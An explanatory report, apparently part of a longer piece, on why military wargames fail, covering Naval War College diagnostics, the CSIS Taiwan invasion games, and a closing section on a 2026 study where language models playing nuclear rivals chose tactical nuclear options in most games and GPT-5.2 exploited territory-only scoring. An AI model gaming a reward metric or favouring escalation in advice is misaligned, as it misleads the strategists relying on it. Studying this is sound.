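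The armed forces have since let at least one embarrassing defeat stand. In a 2021 speech reported by Defense One, General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, said that Blue had "failed miserably" against a Red team that had studied American methods for 20 years. The classified wargame included a battle over Taiwan. Blue had gathered its ships and aircraft so that they could support one another, which made them easy targets. Hyten scrapped the concepts behind that approach, which had guided American operations for decades.

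## How the Naval War College diagnosed its failed games

Most failed wargames get far less attention than Millennium Challenge. In 2003 Robert Rubel, who directed research and analysis in the War Gaming Department of the U.S. Naval War College, wrote an essay on how the armed forces misuse wargames. Some of the games he described ran to the end and produced impressive but unreliable reports. The essay started a discussion between the college and CNA, a research centre that works for the navy. In 2004 Weuve and colleagues turned that discussion into a method for checking a game's design, and included Rubel's essay as an appendix.

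The Naval War College used "pathology" to mean a reason that a game fails to meet objectives that a game could have met. An artifact can therefore be harmless in one game but cause another to fail. A simple model of air combat may be good enough for a game about moving supplies, but if designers reuse it in a game about air combat, its simplifications may decide the result.

### Three artifacts and how they came to light

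The officer who played NAVTAG with his radars off used the change from two-minute to 30-second turns as a missile warning. The designers probably shortened the turns to follow missiles more closely, since a missile flying at 600 knots covers 20 nautical miles in two minutes but only 5 in 30 seconds. Radar transmissions can give away a ship's position, but a ship with its radars off may not see an attack coming. The change in turn length let the officer stay hidden and still be warned of an attack.

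Weuve and colleagues do not record who noticed the trick or whether anyone corrected it, though they mention that the officer's last post before retiring was in the War Gaming Department. The designers could have used 30-second turns throughout, but the game would have needed four times as many turns. They could also have shortened some turns at random. If three out of four changes to a shorter turn had been false alarms, the officer would have revealed his position three times for every real attack.

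An outdated algorithm caused trouble in a large game for students from several war colleges. The umpires used the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS), a computer model of global conflict, to work out the results of moves. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the outcomes. After "some extensive digging", the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That part of the code predated infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it with the rest.

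Suppose an air force flies 100 missions by day and 100 by night, all equally effective in reality. If the program counted each night mission as a quarter of a day mission, it would credit the force with the equivalent of 125 day missions instead of 200. Rubel's essay mentions only the complaints, but a commander who trusted these results would have had good reason to stop flying at night.

The error may also have affected decisions outside the classroom. According to RAND, people used the system to compare military strength and analyse possible conflicts, as well as for training. *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, by Howe, Shlapak and Jones, describes its use by the Joint Staff, which advises the country's military leaders. Their project led to changes in the air-warfare model, but it is unclear whether these included the night-time figure. RAND also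 published a list of the system's known limitations, but such a list can't include an assumption that everyone has forgotten.

In another large game, several linked simulations fed a shared electronic map. Because the game moved quickly and the models were limited, the map sometimes showed a group of similar Red units as one symbol, without the players knowing. The pace also overwhelmed the umpires. When Blue destroyed some of these units, the umpires reported it by text chat, but the map did not change. Blue's commanders noticed the mismatch and stopped trusting the map altogether.

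Their distrust was sensible, because if one symbol stands for six missile batteries and Blue destroys four, the chat shows four losses while the map shows one intact battery. A commander can't tell which source is wrong, or whether they refer to the same batteries. The defect also spoiled any findings about how well commanders could work from a shared map. In his essay, Rubel doesn't mention anyone fixing it during the game, and he says that any analysis of the players' shared awareness would have had to account for it.

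In a 2006 article, Rubel argues that the faulty map shouldn't be excused as the "fog of war", the confusion that real commanders face. Designers can build in realistic uncertainty, for example by showing players only what their reconnaissance could see. But unless the designers planned for a particular kind of misinformation, analysts can't treat a display error as an enemy deception or a realistic equipment failure.

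### Game Element Analysis, step by step

Rubel's essay described five broad kinds of failure. Stephen Downes-Martin, a colleague at the college, expanded these into about twenty. Both lists relied mainly on games that people remembered going wrong, so they could easily miss failures that nobody had noticed. Weuve and colleagues therefore started instead from the parts every wargame has, using Perla's list of these parts and adding some of their own.

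Their ten elements are the game's objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and audience. The database holds facts such as the number of ships on each side, while the models determine what happens when those ships fight. Infrastructure means the rooms, computers and networks. The audience includes anyone outside the game interested in its results, and it is one of the elements because players may behave differently if they know Congress will read the report.

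The designers first agree with the sponsor on objectives that a game can meet. For each element of the game, they then consider how it can fail and answer a set of questions about it. Several designers can divide the elements among themselves. The table lists some of the failures and questions for the elements that most directly produce a game's results.

| Element | How it can fail | Questions for the designers |
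|---|---|---|
| Models | They are wrong, too simple or too hard to use. Players distrust sound results, or controllers trust bad ones. | What are the models' limitations? Can the controllers spot a failure? |
| Rules | They misrepresent reality, leave situations uncovered or confuse people. | Do the rules cover everything necessary? What are players doing from moment to moment? |
| Players | They lack the right experience, misunderstand their roles, get bored or feel that their choices don't matter. | Do the people who actually turn up suit their roles? |
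| Controllers | There are too few of them, they have other duties, or those playing Red forget that they work for control. | How many does the game need? What else might get in their way? |

The questions would have helped with the shared map. Designers are supposed to estimate how many events the models and controllers must process and how long each takes. If Blue destroys 40 units an hour and each loss takes three minutes to enter, every hour of play creates two hours of data entry, so the game needs at least two people for this job alone, or a slower pace.

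They might also have exposed the RSAS error, but only if someone had looked closely enough to find the night-time figure. The NAVTAG flaw would have been even harder to catch. The list includes scenarios that give players information a real commander would lack, but its questions about rules cover whether people understand them and whether they are complete and realistic. A designer could answer yes to all of these without noticing that the turn length gave away an attack. It would help to ask what players can learn from the way the game runs.

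The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) applies the framework to cyber wargames and identifies participants, databases and scenarios as the elements where the nature of cyber tools creates uncertainty. Hanson's *Improving Operational Wargaming* (2016) uses it to examine the Japanese rehearsal for Midway and finds faults in six elements. Hanson criticises the officials for twice rejecting inconvenient outcomes. Rubel, however, thinks the umpires were right to overrule the hits on the carriers, and that the real mistake was ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. The framework can help identify a decision that needs scrutiny, but people may still disagree about whether it was wrong.

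### Three levels of rules

Weuve and colleagues use ideas from *Rules of Play*, a 2004 book by the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman, to explain how players can win within the rules and still spoil a game. A game has written rules, which tell players what they may do, and underlying rules, the formal logic that determines what follows from each move. It also has unwritten rules of conduct, such as not refusing to take a turn when you are about to lose.

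Two games can have different written rules but the same underlying ones. In one simple game, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can go in a grid:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking a square in tic-tac-toe, although the instructions for the two games look nothing alike.

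In NAVTAG, the written rules evidently let a player switch radars on at any time, and the underlying rules linked the turn length to incoming missiles. Only an unwritten rule, that players should act only on what a real commander could know, forbade them from treating a change in turn length as a missile warning and switching on their radars. The designers could have repaired the game by changing the underlying rule, without changing the players' instructions.

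### Why an unsportsmanlike player makes a better tester than a cheat

Salen and Zimmerman also distinguish five types of player. Standard players accept the game and its limits, and dedicated players do the same with more zeal. Unsportsmanlike players break the unwritten rules but follow the written ones. Cheats secretly break the written rules, and spoilsports refuse to accept the game.

Suppose two NAVTAG players survive every attack. One secretly alters the computer's record of damage, and the other watches the turn length. The cheat's success shows that the record was badly protected but reveals little about the naval model, which might be excellent. The unsportsmanlike player's success comes from the rules themselves, so any player or tester could reproduce it from a list of moves. Cheating can still show whether controllers are able to enforce the rules. But Weuve and colleagues consider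 outright cheating rare in professional military games, so exploits of the rules are probably the greater danger.

They use the term "degenerative strategy" for a way of playing that wins every time, usually by exploiting a flaw in the game's design. Dedicated players may use one as readily as unsportsmanlike players. The designers may have known about the flaw and accepted it as a necessary simplification.

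*War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, describes the college's later practice of testing a game in several rounds. The game's own team first tries out the basic design. About two months before the game, a full test brings together the people, procedures and technology. Testers from outside the team can reveal problems the team did not expect. The handbook focuses mainly on whether newcomers understand the instructions and have enough time. A tester told to win by any legal means would probably find different faults.

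### Logging assumptions

Testing can't settle everything in advance, because players do things no rule covers and umpires have to improvise. Rubel's essay gives the example of an umpire who lets a Marine brigade join its equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this is possible. Such a hand wave may be reasonable in a game about future forces. It becomes dangerous when the umpire doesn't record it, because senior officers who read the report can't tell which results depended on it. A hand wave can also wrongly stop a player from doing something realistic.

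Rubel's remedy is for the game director to insist that umpires keep track of their major assumptions. For the brigade that crosses a river overnight, a log might look like this:

| Turn | Ruling | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The brigade crosses the river overnight | It has bridging equipment |
| 3 | Red does not react | Bad weather hides the crossing |
| 4 | The brigade captures an airfield | All its vehicles got across |

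If analysts later discover that the brigade had no bridging equipment, they can reject the crossing and the capture of the airfield that depended on it. They may still learn from Blue's decision to head for the airfield, since the commander believed the crossing was possible. Without the log, the analysts might accept all three results or have to discard the whole game.

Keeping a log takes umpires' time, and the shared-map game shows that they may have little to spare. Recording only the major assumptions takes less time, but umpires can record only the assumptions they are aware of, so no umpire's log would have included the 25 per cent figure in RSAS.

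### Tracing results back to rulings

Rubel recommends that analysts treat a game like military history, using a method from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. The analysts establish what happened, trace each effect to its causes and then judge the means the players used. In a wargame, the causes include umpires' rulings and dice as well as players' decisions.

Rubel gives the admittedly contrived example of two games in which Blue loses several littoral combat ships, small warships built for coastal waters. The first game is about the ships, so the umpires assess their defences carefully. The second is about command and communication, and the umpires sink some ships only to see how commanders handle the damage reports. Anyone who adds up the losses from both games will conclude that the ship is more vulnerable than the evidence shows.

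Dice can mislead analysts too. In a board game at the college, a small Red fleet scored a hit only when a ten-sided die showed one or two. Red did this five times in a row and hammered a larger Blue fleet. The chance of five successive hits is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

A Blue player protested that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Such a result would stand out as a fluke over a thousand repetitions, but most wargames are played only once. Designers can replace dice with tables that always give the same result for the same ratio of forces. This makes the effect of the players' decisions clearer, but it removes luck, along with any unusual skill or incompetence among the simulated crews.

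### Debriefs and complaints

Records of moves and rulings do not show why players acted as they did. Downes-Martin estimates that 90 per cent of a game's data is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it immediately. Militaries customarily hold a "hot wash", a discussion straight after an exercise, but this is not enough by itself. Weuve and colleagues warn that a loose discussion produces opinions and feelings but not the data behind them.

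The procedure in the handbook edited by Burns starts during play. With each move, a team writes down its actions, reasons and intended outcome. Because players record their reasons before they know the outcome, those reasons are less likely to be distorted by hindsight. Usually two observers per team take notes on the discussion, so that one can check the other. Players also fill in questionnaires, and at a final meeting they type answers to the analysts' prepared questions. The full analysis and report take up to two months.

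Players' explanations can show that a move that looks deliberate in the record was an artifact of the game. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports on a conference where the political scientist Reid Pauly described a Cold War game in which a Red team playing the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons. The players explained that they couldn't think of anything else and might have decided differently with more time. They had submitted the strike order as a contingency, and the control team carried it out without giving them the chance to confirm it. One conference participant suspected that the game's mechanics had produced the attack, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

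Complaints during play can also reveal an artifact, as they did with RSAS. That error made a good option look bad, and score-seeking agents don't uncover errors of that kind. The air commanders presumably objected because they had a good idea of what aircraft could do at night. But not every complaint points to an error, because players often "fight the scenario", as Rubel notes, objecting to the story or the forces in case they lose. A complaint is a reason to check the model before deciding who is right.

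Players are also less likely to complain about an error that helps them. Blue had good reason to question the low effectiveness of its aircraft, but the NAVTAG officer had little reason to report a free missile warning. Analysts therefore need to hear from both sides. They also need to explain results well enough for players to tell a bad plan from a bad ruling, so that their complaints are useful. Rubel's essay describes umpires who told a Blue commander what percentage of the force had been lost but not why, and who dismissed further questions as too tactical.

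Some wargamers think umpires need as much scrutiny as players. By contrast, Pete Pellegrino argued at the 2022 conference that if you concentrate on the umpires' results instead of the players' decisions, you have "your eye on the wrong ball". Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, sees a problem with this approach in games about unfamiliar subjects, such as a regional nuclear war. With so little experience or data to rely on, the umpires are the game's dominant players rather than impartial controllers, and their rulings shape the players' next decisions. If Downes-Martin is right, a debrief should also cover the umpires' reasons for their rulings.

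### Limiting the conclusions

Analysts who find an artifact after a game usually can't replay the game, but they can still work out which conclusions the artifact affects. In 2000, the college's annual Global game examined whether networked computers would help Blue's commanders make faster decisions at the start of a war. A small group of experts appointed by control played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed this group to decide quickly. Blue struck first and won decisively, and the official report praised the speed that the network had made possible. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the simulated leadership was too unrealistic to support that judgement.

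Suppose that the network cut the military staff's planning time from 12 hours to 4. Its effect on the total depends on how long the national leaders take:

| Leaders' decision time | Total without the network | Total with the network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 5 hours | 62% |
| 48 hours | 60 hours | 52 hours | 13% |

The game could still have shown that the staff worked faster with the network, but not that this would win a war, because real leaders might have taken two days or refused to strike first.

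Fixed timetables create a similar problem. A game that has to finish in three days may skip several weeks of the simulated war to reach the phase that interests the sponsor. The umpires then have to assume what the players would have done in between, so the players' next decisions start from a situation they did not create. Rubel writes that game reports rarely, if ever, disclose this. He would rather let some games end early and continue from the same point in a later game. The sponsor would get fewer answers in a year but could trust them more.

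### Limits of the method

Weuve and colleagues describe their approach as "not, strictly speaking, scientific" and as the beginning of a discussion. They looked for existing theory on game design and found little of use. Perla's framework gave them a more complete set of headings, but they still listed many of the failures under those headings from memory. They did not test whether games designed with their method failed less often than others.

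They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, but acknowledge that a healthy game may still contribute to a pattern of gaming that undermines the larger effort it was meant to support. They also accept that designers can compensate for military culture in their games but can't remove it.

Some sponsors do not want to find faults in their games. Rubel's essay describes sponsors who decide the results beforehand and then invite hand-picked participants to discuss them. Rubel doubted that anyone could fix this while large contracts and careers were at stake, and suggested an inspector general to observe and criticise major wargames. According to the 2006 article, Rubel did not expect outside contractors to solve the problem, because their hope for more work gives them an incentive to tell sponsors what they want to hear. Rubel preferred the military colleges, provided that their staff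 could not be fired for running a game with an unwelcome result.

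## The CSIS Taiwan games and formal checks of validity

Rubel hoped that an inspector or a protected staff would find the faults in military games. Designers can also publish their rules so that anyone can look for faults. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did much of this with a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) explains how the game was built, lists its main assumptions and reports the results of 24 runs. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

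Each turn covered three and a half days, and most runs lasted about six turns. Players moved ships and aircraft squadrons around a map of the western Pacific, and ground forces around a more detailed map of Taiwan. Fixed rules determined the results of most combat.

### Rules from history and weapons data

The designers could base a rule on a similar past operation, or they could estimate how often each weapon works and combine the estimates. They used history to set the rate at which China could land troops. The standard assumption matched American landings late in the Second World War, and a less favourable one, 30 per cent lower, matched British landings in the Falklands in 1982.

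History is a useful check on test data, which can be badly wrong. Air Force tests projected that the AIM-9J missile would hit its target 92 per cent of the time, but in Vietnam it hit 13 per cent of the time. However, when the designers wrote their rules, they knew of no mass attack with precision ballistic missiles on defended targets, so they had little historical evidence about such attacks.

The rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles uses both methods:

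| Stage | Missiles that get through | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and flight | 85% | Launches in the 1991 Gulf War |
| Two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit | 9% | Tests and published estimates |
| Final guidance | 90% | Past attacks on undefended civilian targets |
| Close-in defences and jamming | 30% | Past attacks on warships without interceptors |

Multiplying the four gives the chance that a missile hits:

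0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.021, or about 2 per cent

The designers added a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake by each side and turned the result into a dice table. Players roll a 20-sided die for every 25 missiles:

| Roll | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | No hits |
| 7–13 | One hit |
| 14–17 | Two hits |
| 18–19 | Three hits |
| 20 | All the ships are destroyed |

In the designers' example, Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at three American warships. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which makes three hits and puts all three ships out of action.

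Because the rule is public, readers can check it, and it contains an arithmetic error. The probabilities printed above the rolls total only 95 per cent, because the entry for two hits is 15 per cent when four faces out of 20 make 20 per cent. A larger discrepancy is that, if each missile hits or misses independently, the percentages imply no hits in nearly 60 per cent of salvos, even after allowing for the disasters, while the dice give no hits in 30 per cent. The designers may have had a reason to make the table harsher on ships, but their example doesn't include one.

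Parts of the game were not public, and others depended on judgement. The designers withheld some models until officials could review them, because one designer holds a security clearance. Umpires still ruled on situations the rules didn't cover, and the staff decided how to score each run when play stopped. The report's summary says the rules stayed the same from the first run to the last, but a later chapter mentions slight changes in response to players' advice.

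### How far the results moved

The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even two values for each would give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations. They ran the most likely combination, the base scenario, three times. In the other runs they changed one or more assumptions, mostly in China's favour.

| Average per run | Base | Favourable to China | Favourable to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
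| Chinese troops ashore at the end | 30,000 | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| Area held by China (km²) | 2,600 | 6,240 | 780 |
| US aircraft lost | 270 | 484 | 200 |
| US ships lost | 17 | 14 | 8 |
| Chinese ships lost | 138 | 113 | 129 |

None of these runs ended in a Chinese victory, though some ended in stalemates that favoured China. The number is unclear because Cancian and colleagues mention both 19 and 18 runs favourable to China, but the counts for the other categories leave only 17. China did win outright in two extreme scenarios. In one, Taiwan fought alone and held out for ten weeks. In the other, called Ragnarok, the United States had no bases in Japan and its bombers were ineffective.

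American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, partly because some players rushed reinforcements to bases within range of Chinese missiles. About 90 per cent of the losses happened on the ground, so giving the Americans better pilots and stealth fighters made little difference.

Repeating the game also kept a single unusual result from misleading the designers. In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend the coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. If the designers had stopped after that run, they would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless.

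The US Navy lost two aircraft carriers in every base run, which the designers attribute partly to the starting positions set by the scenario. To warn China, both carriers were placed off Okinawa, where they were easy to hit. Changing this assumption to keep the fleet further back reduced the losses. But American doctrine calls for sending forces forward in a crisis, so the navy might make the same mistake in reality.

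### Working through one missile

The assumption the designers tested most was about the JASSM-ER, a long-range American missile for attacking targets on land. Public documents don't make clear whether it could also hit moving ships. This matters because the United States expected to have about 3,650 JASSM-ERs in 2026, but only about 450 LRASMs, a related missile designed to sink ships.

By a rough calculation, about 5.6 per cent of subsonic anti-ship missiles hit their targets in the base scenario. The designers also considered a hit rate of 25 per cent, because 27 per cent of missiles fired at alert, defended warships since 1967 had hit.

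| Hit rate | Hits from 450 LRASMs | Hits from 3,650 JASSM-ERs, if equally capable |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 25 | 204 |
| 25% | 113 | 913 |

China's invasion fleet had about 96 large amphibious ships. If ship defences work well, the LRASMs can't destroy it by themselves, and the JASSM-ER could be decisive even if it is much less capable against ships. The question about the JASSM-ER matters much less if ship defences work badly, because the LRASMs might then be enough.

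In the base scenario, where the JASSM-ER had a modest ability to hit ships, two runs ended in a clear Chinese defeat and one in a stalemate leaning against China. When the designers removed that ability and changed nothing else, they reported one clear defeat and two stalemates leaning against China. The Americans had to rely on shorter-range weapons against ships, which exposed more of their aircraft, and used the JASSM-ER against ports and air bases instead. If the scenario also banned attacks on the Chinese mainland, most of those targets were off limits too.

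So the result held, though China's defeat was slower and less certain. A reader who doubts that the JASSM-ER can hit ships can still accept the main conclusion. However, three runs are not much evidence. If China had a 30 per cent chance of winning each run, three runs would still produce no Chinese victory about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The players also differed between runs, and the designers don't claim to have measured cause and effect.

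When a scenario reverses the conclusion, readers can see which conditions the conclusion depends on. The Ragnarok scenario suggests that access to Japanese bases is one of them, and readers can ask how likely Japan is to refuse access. But the designers also neutralised the American bombers in Ragnarok, so it doesn't show that losing the bases alone would be enough for China to win.

The designers summarised all this in a scorecard that grades the effect of each assumption from marginal to decisive, but not how likely the assumption is to be wrong. Most runs changed several assumptions at once, so the grades rely heavily on the designers' judgement.

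The runs also could not expose an error that they all shared. To save time, the designers calculated China's opening missile strike on Taiwan in advance and used the same result in every run. They disagreed about whether China could destroy Taiwan's underground hangars, and decided that it could not. If they were wrong, the variations among the 24 runs could not correct the mistake. Randomised simulators for training AI agents have the same limitation.

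### Critics and later games

The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) criticised the game in August 2022, before the full report came out. It objected that the designers assumed Japan would enter the war, ignored China's electronic warfare and used dice instead of computer simulation.

The published rules answer the objection about Japan fairly well. In the base scenario, Japan fights only if China attacks Japan or the American bases there, and in one of the three base runs the Chinese players left those bases alone. The objection about electronic warfare is stronger. The rules include jamming of missiles and satellites, but the designers never tested a large Chinese advantage in electronic warfare.

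The designers also disagree with people in government who think that nobody can model such a war without classified data. They argue that errors in classified data can last longer because fewer people are able to challenge them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models with accurate weapons data predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties because they assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones. Outside analysts who looked at Israel's victory in 1967 predicted fewer casualties and were closer to the actual number.

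Classified games have reportedly gone much worse for the United States. Cancian and colleagues suggest that many of them cover only the first few days, when American forces are weakest, or are meant to stress-test a plan. Their explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because the Pentagon hasn't published the assumptions behind the simulated defeat that General Hyten described in his 2021 speech.

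CSIS has since used many varied runs to study a blockade of Taiwan. It ran 26 games for *Lights Out?* and concluded that a blockade would not be a cheap or safe option for China, because it could escalate into a large war. Mark Cancian said in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that many of the scenarios led to huge convoy battles.

### Peer review and separate roles

Published rules help only if the people running the game apply them honestly. In October 2017, a working group of experienced wargamers considered how games deceive decision-makers, on purpose or not. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and leads to bad decisions. Such a game does more harm than one that is obviously useless.

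The group borrowed three warning signs from a study of scientific fraud. The culprits usually thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three are common in wargaming. The group recommended several checks:

| Check | What it examines | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent peer review board | The game from its objectives and data to its adjudication and analysis | Beliefs that the reviewers share, or an old figure deep in a program |
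| Sponsors may play Red, but not Blue or umpire | Who can steer Blue's moves and the rulings | Pressure through the budget or the choice of scenario |
| Written adjudication rules | Whether umpires rule consistently | Rules that are consistent but wrong |
| Play-testing to break the game | Whether players can exploit weak points | Errors that make a good strategy look bad |

At the Midway rehearsal, Admiral Ugaki reduced the number of hits on the carriers, and his own staff had an invasion plan to defend. Keeping sponsors away from the umpire's table would have prevented this, but it might also have prevented a useful correction if the dice really did give the bombers too many hits. A peer review board could have examined the odds before play, when nobody knew which side they would favour.

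Some of the group's recommendations work against each other. The group would bar the sponsor from adjudicating but have the sponsor approve the adjudication rules, which could give a determined sponsor most of the same influence. The group's working definition of validity requires suitable objectives, play that follows the design, and honest and complete reporting, but it doesn't require the rules to resemble real war. The group called the definition insufficient, and Perla's standard, that a game should represent real problems, adds the missing requirement.

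CSIS met some of these standards. A foundation funded the games, rather than a military service with a weapon to promote, and reviewers from outside CSIS read the draft. But CSIS separated roles less, because the designers also ran the games and judged the outcomes.

Some wargamers think such checks miss the point. Justin Peachy, writing for CNA in 2021, argued that sponsors need quick answers to hard problems and that more layers of quality control don't provide them. One military command had renamed an exercise an "event" just to avoid an argument about whether it counted as a wargame. Peachy wanted to judge games by their outputs and warned against mistaking a rigorous game for an effective one. But nobody can compare most of those outputs with a real war, so a recommendation from a bad game may look just as useful as one from a good game. Examining the methods is often the only way to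 tell them apart.

### Dice, computers and expert umpires

ICAS wanted computer simulation to replace the dice, and others have pressed the Naval War College to let models and algorithms determine outcomes. Supporters expect this to make games more rigorous, and computers can handle more detail. Burns and colleagues describe a talk at the college's 2022 forum on using STORM, a large computer model of military campaigns, as the umpire. Players would give orders through a point-and-click interface, and the model would calculate how air, sea and ground forces affected one another.

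*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) replies that this often produces only the appearance of rigour. A model of a future war needs assumptions about untested weapons and the enemy's behaviour, and programmers may bury them in the code. People also tend to accept a computer's results without question. Players can argue with an expert who rules that a carrier has sunk, but they are less likely to argue with a detailed chart and may instead start trying to "beat the machine".

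Compton's position is more moderate than the article's title suggests. CSIS followed his approach to analytical wargaming, in which designers build models from evidence before play begins. He and his co-authors would use computers to calculate the outcomes of common engagements in advance, so that umpires could look them up in a table. They would also use computers to determine which sensors can detect which ships, since this depends mostly on physics, and to sort through players' notes after the game.

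The two sides disagree partly about whether anyone can inspect the ruling. The CSIS dice table and a campaign model are both rigid, but a reader can check the table in a few minutes. An expert's ruling can also be open to challenge, provided the expert explains it. Human adjudication isn't always transparent, although Compton and colleagues describe it that way. Rubel met umpires who wouldn't tell a commander why a force had suffered its losses.

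Rigid rules make it easier to compare runs. Suppose the designers change both the umpire and an assumption about missiles between two runs, and the invasion succeeds in one but fails in the other. They can't tell whether the missiles or the umpire changed the outcome. If both runs use the same rigid rules, they can at least exclude the umpire.

But rigid rules are easier to exploit, because they can allow moves that a human umpire would refuse. In the CSIS example, 96 missiles count as four full salvos of 25. If the rules rounded every salvo up in this way, a player could fire the same missiles in eight groups of 12 and get eight rolls of the die, doubling the average number of hits.

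Purely computerised play can also produce mistakes that people wouldn't make. Cancian and colleagues imagine a model in which aircraft attack ships with their longest-range missiles until they run out. The program then sends the aircraft in close, where the ships destroy them all, whereas a human commander would pick another target. The designers mention AlphaStar, a program that learned to play StarCraft II, as a promising way to explore far more strategies than people can. Such a program would avoid these mistakes but would also be very good at finding tricks like the eight small salvos.

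Some questions have no good rules to exploit. Participants in the 2022 forum found it relatively easy to adjudicate weapons hitting targets, and much harder to adjudicate reconnaissance, public opinion or attempts to deter an enemy. For example, a team might move a fleet as a warning it thinks is obvious, and the other team might not notice. Burns and colleagues suggest that analysts survey both teams and compare what one meant with what the other understood, instead of deciding whether the warning worked. But the wording of a survey can itself suggest ideas to the players.

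## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose an option that the study counts as tactical nuclear use. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, though much of the coverage treated the result as a warning about AI judgement.

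Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, doesn't expect anyone to let a chatbot launch missiles. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he says the realistic concern is decision support, because language models already advise human strategists.

### Payne's tournament

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One side, State Alpha, had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other, State Beta, had a much larger army.

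On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two models moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

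A side won as soon as it led by 5 points of territory. A game could also end when a side surrendered, when both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or when time ran out. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

The study reports the same figure, 95 per cent, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first measure, and a news article, *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026), uses the second. "Tactical use" covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including two that are worded as threats, threatening major cities (850) and giving a final warning (950). A game in which a model threatened cities without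 firing anything would therefore count, so the share of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be lower than 95 per cent.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases were accidents, in which the simulator randomly replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, never with a milder one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

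### How the rules rewarded escalation

Each turn, the side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference. Suppose, for example, that a difference of 100 shifts half a point of territory (an invented rate) and that the opponent chooses a major conventional attack, which has a value of 80.

| Action | Value used for scoring | Territory gained |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the starting line | 0 | −0.40 |
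| Threaten major cities, before any nuclear use | 350 | +1.35 |
| Limited nuclear strike | 450 | +1.85 |
| Threaten major cities, after nuclear use | 850 | +3.85 |
| All-out nuclear attack | 1,000 | +4.60 |

The second and fourth rows differ because of a rule that Payne added to reflect the idea that the gravest threats become credible only through action. Until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, those threats counted for no more than an ordinary nuclear threat. In the scoring, the rule made a limited strike worth more than any threat and raised the value of every later threat.

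The rules also left out most of what makes nuclear war a disaster for the winner. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but only territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths carried no penalty. If an attack brought a side's lead to 5 points, the game ended before the victim could retaliate. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A strategy that relied on these absent consequences would be an exploit.

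The written scenarios also favored escalation. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, both players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that success required nuclear action. According to *AI Goes Nuclear*, a senior researcher at RAND questioned whether the design itself encouraged escalation.

But the rules did not force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The scoring also can't fully explain why no model ever chose one of the eight concessions. The smallest concession has a value of −5, so at the rate in the table it would have lowered the score by only 0.025 points more than returning to the starting line. The scenarios' warnings about weakness may have mattered more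 than the scoring, especially as the models couldn't see the values.

Unlike the dogfighting agents, the language models had not trained on their game and had only the prompt and the record of earlier turns to work from. This information was enough for GPT-5.2 to call territory "the only victory metric" as a deadline approached.

### What a deadline changes

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as passive without a deadline and ruthless with one. The other two models hardly changed how far they escalated.

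| Model | Average action value, no deadline | Average action value, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

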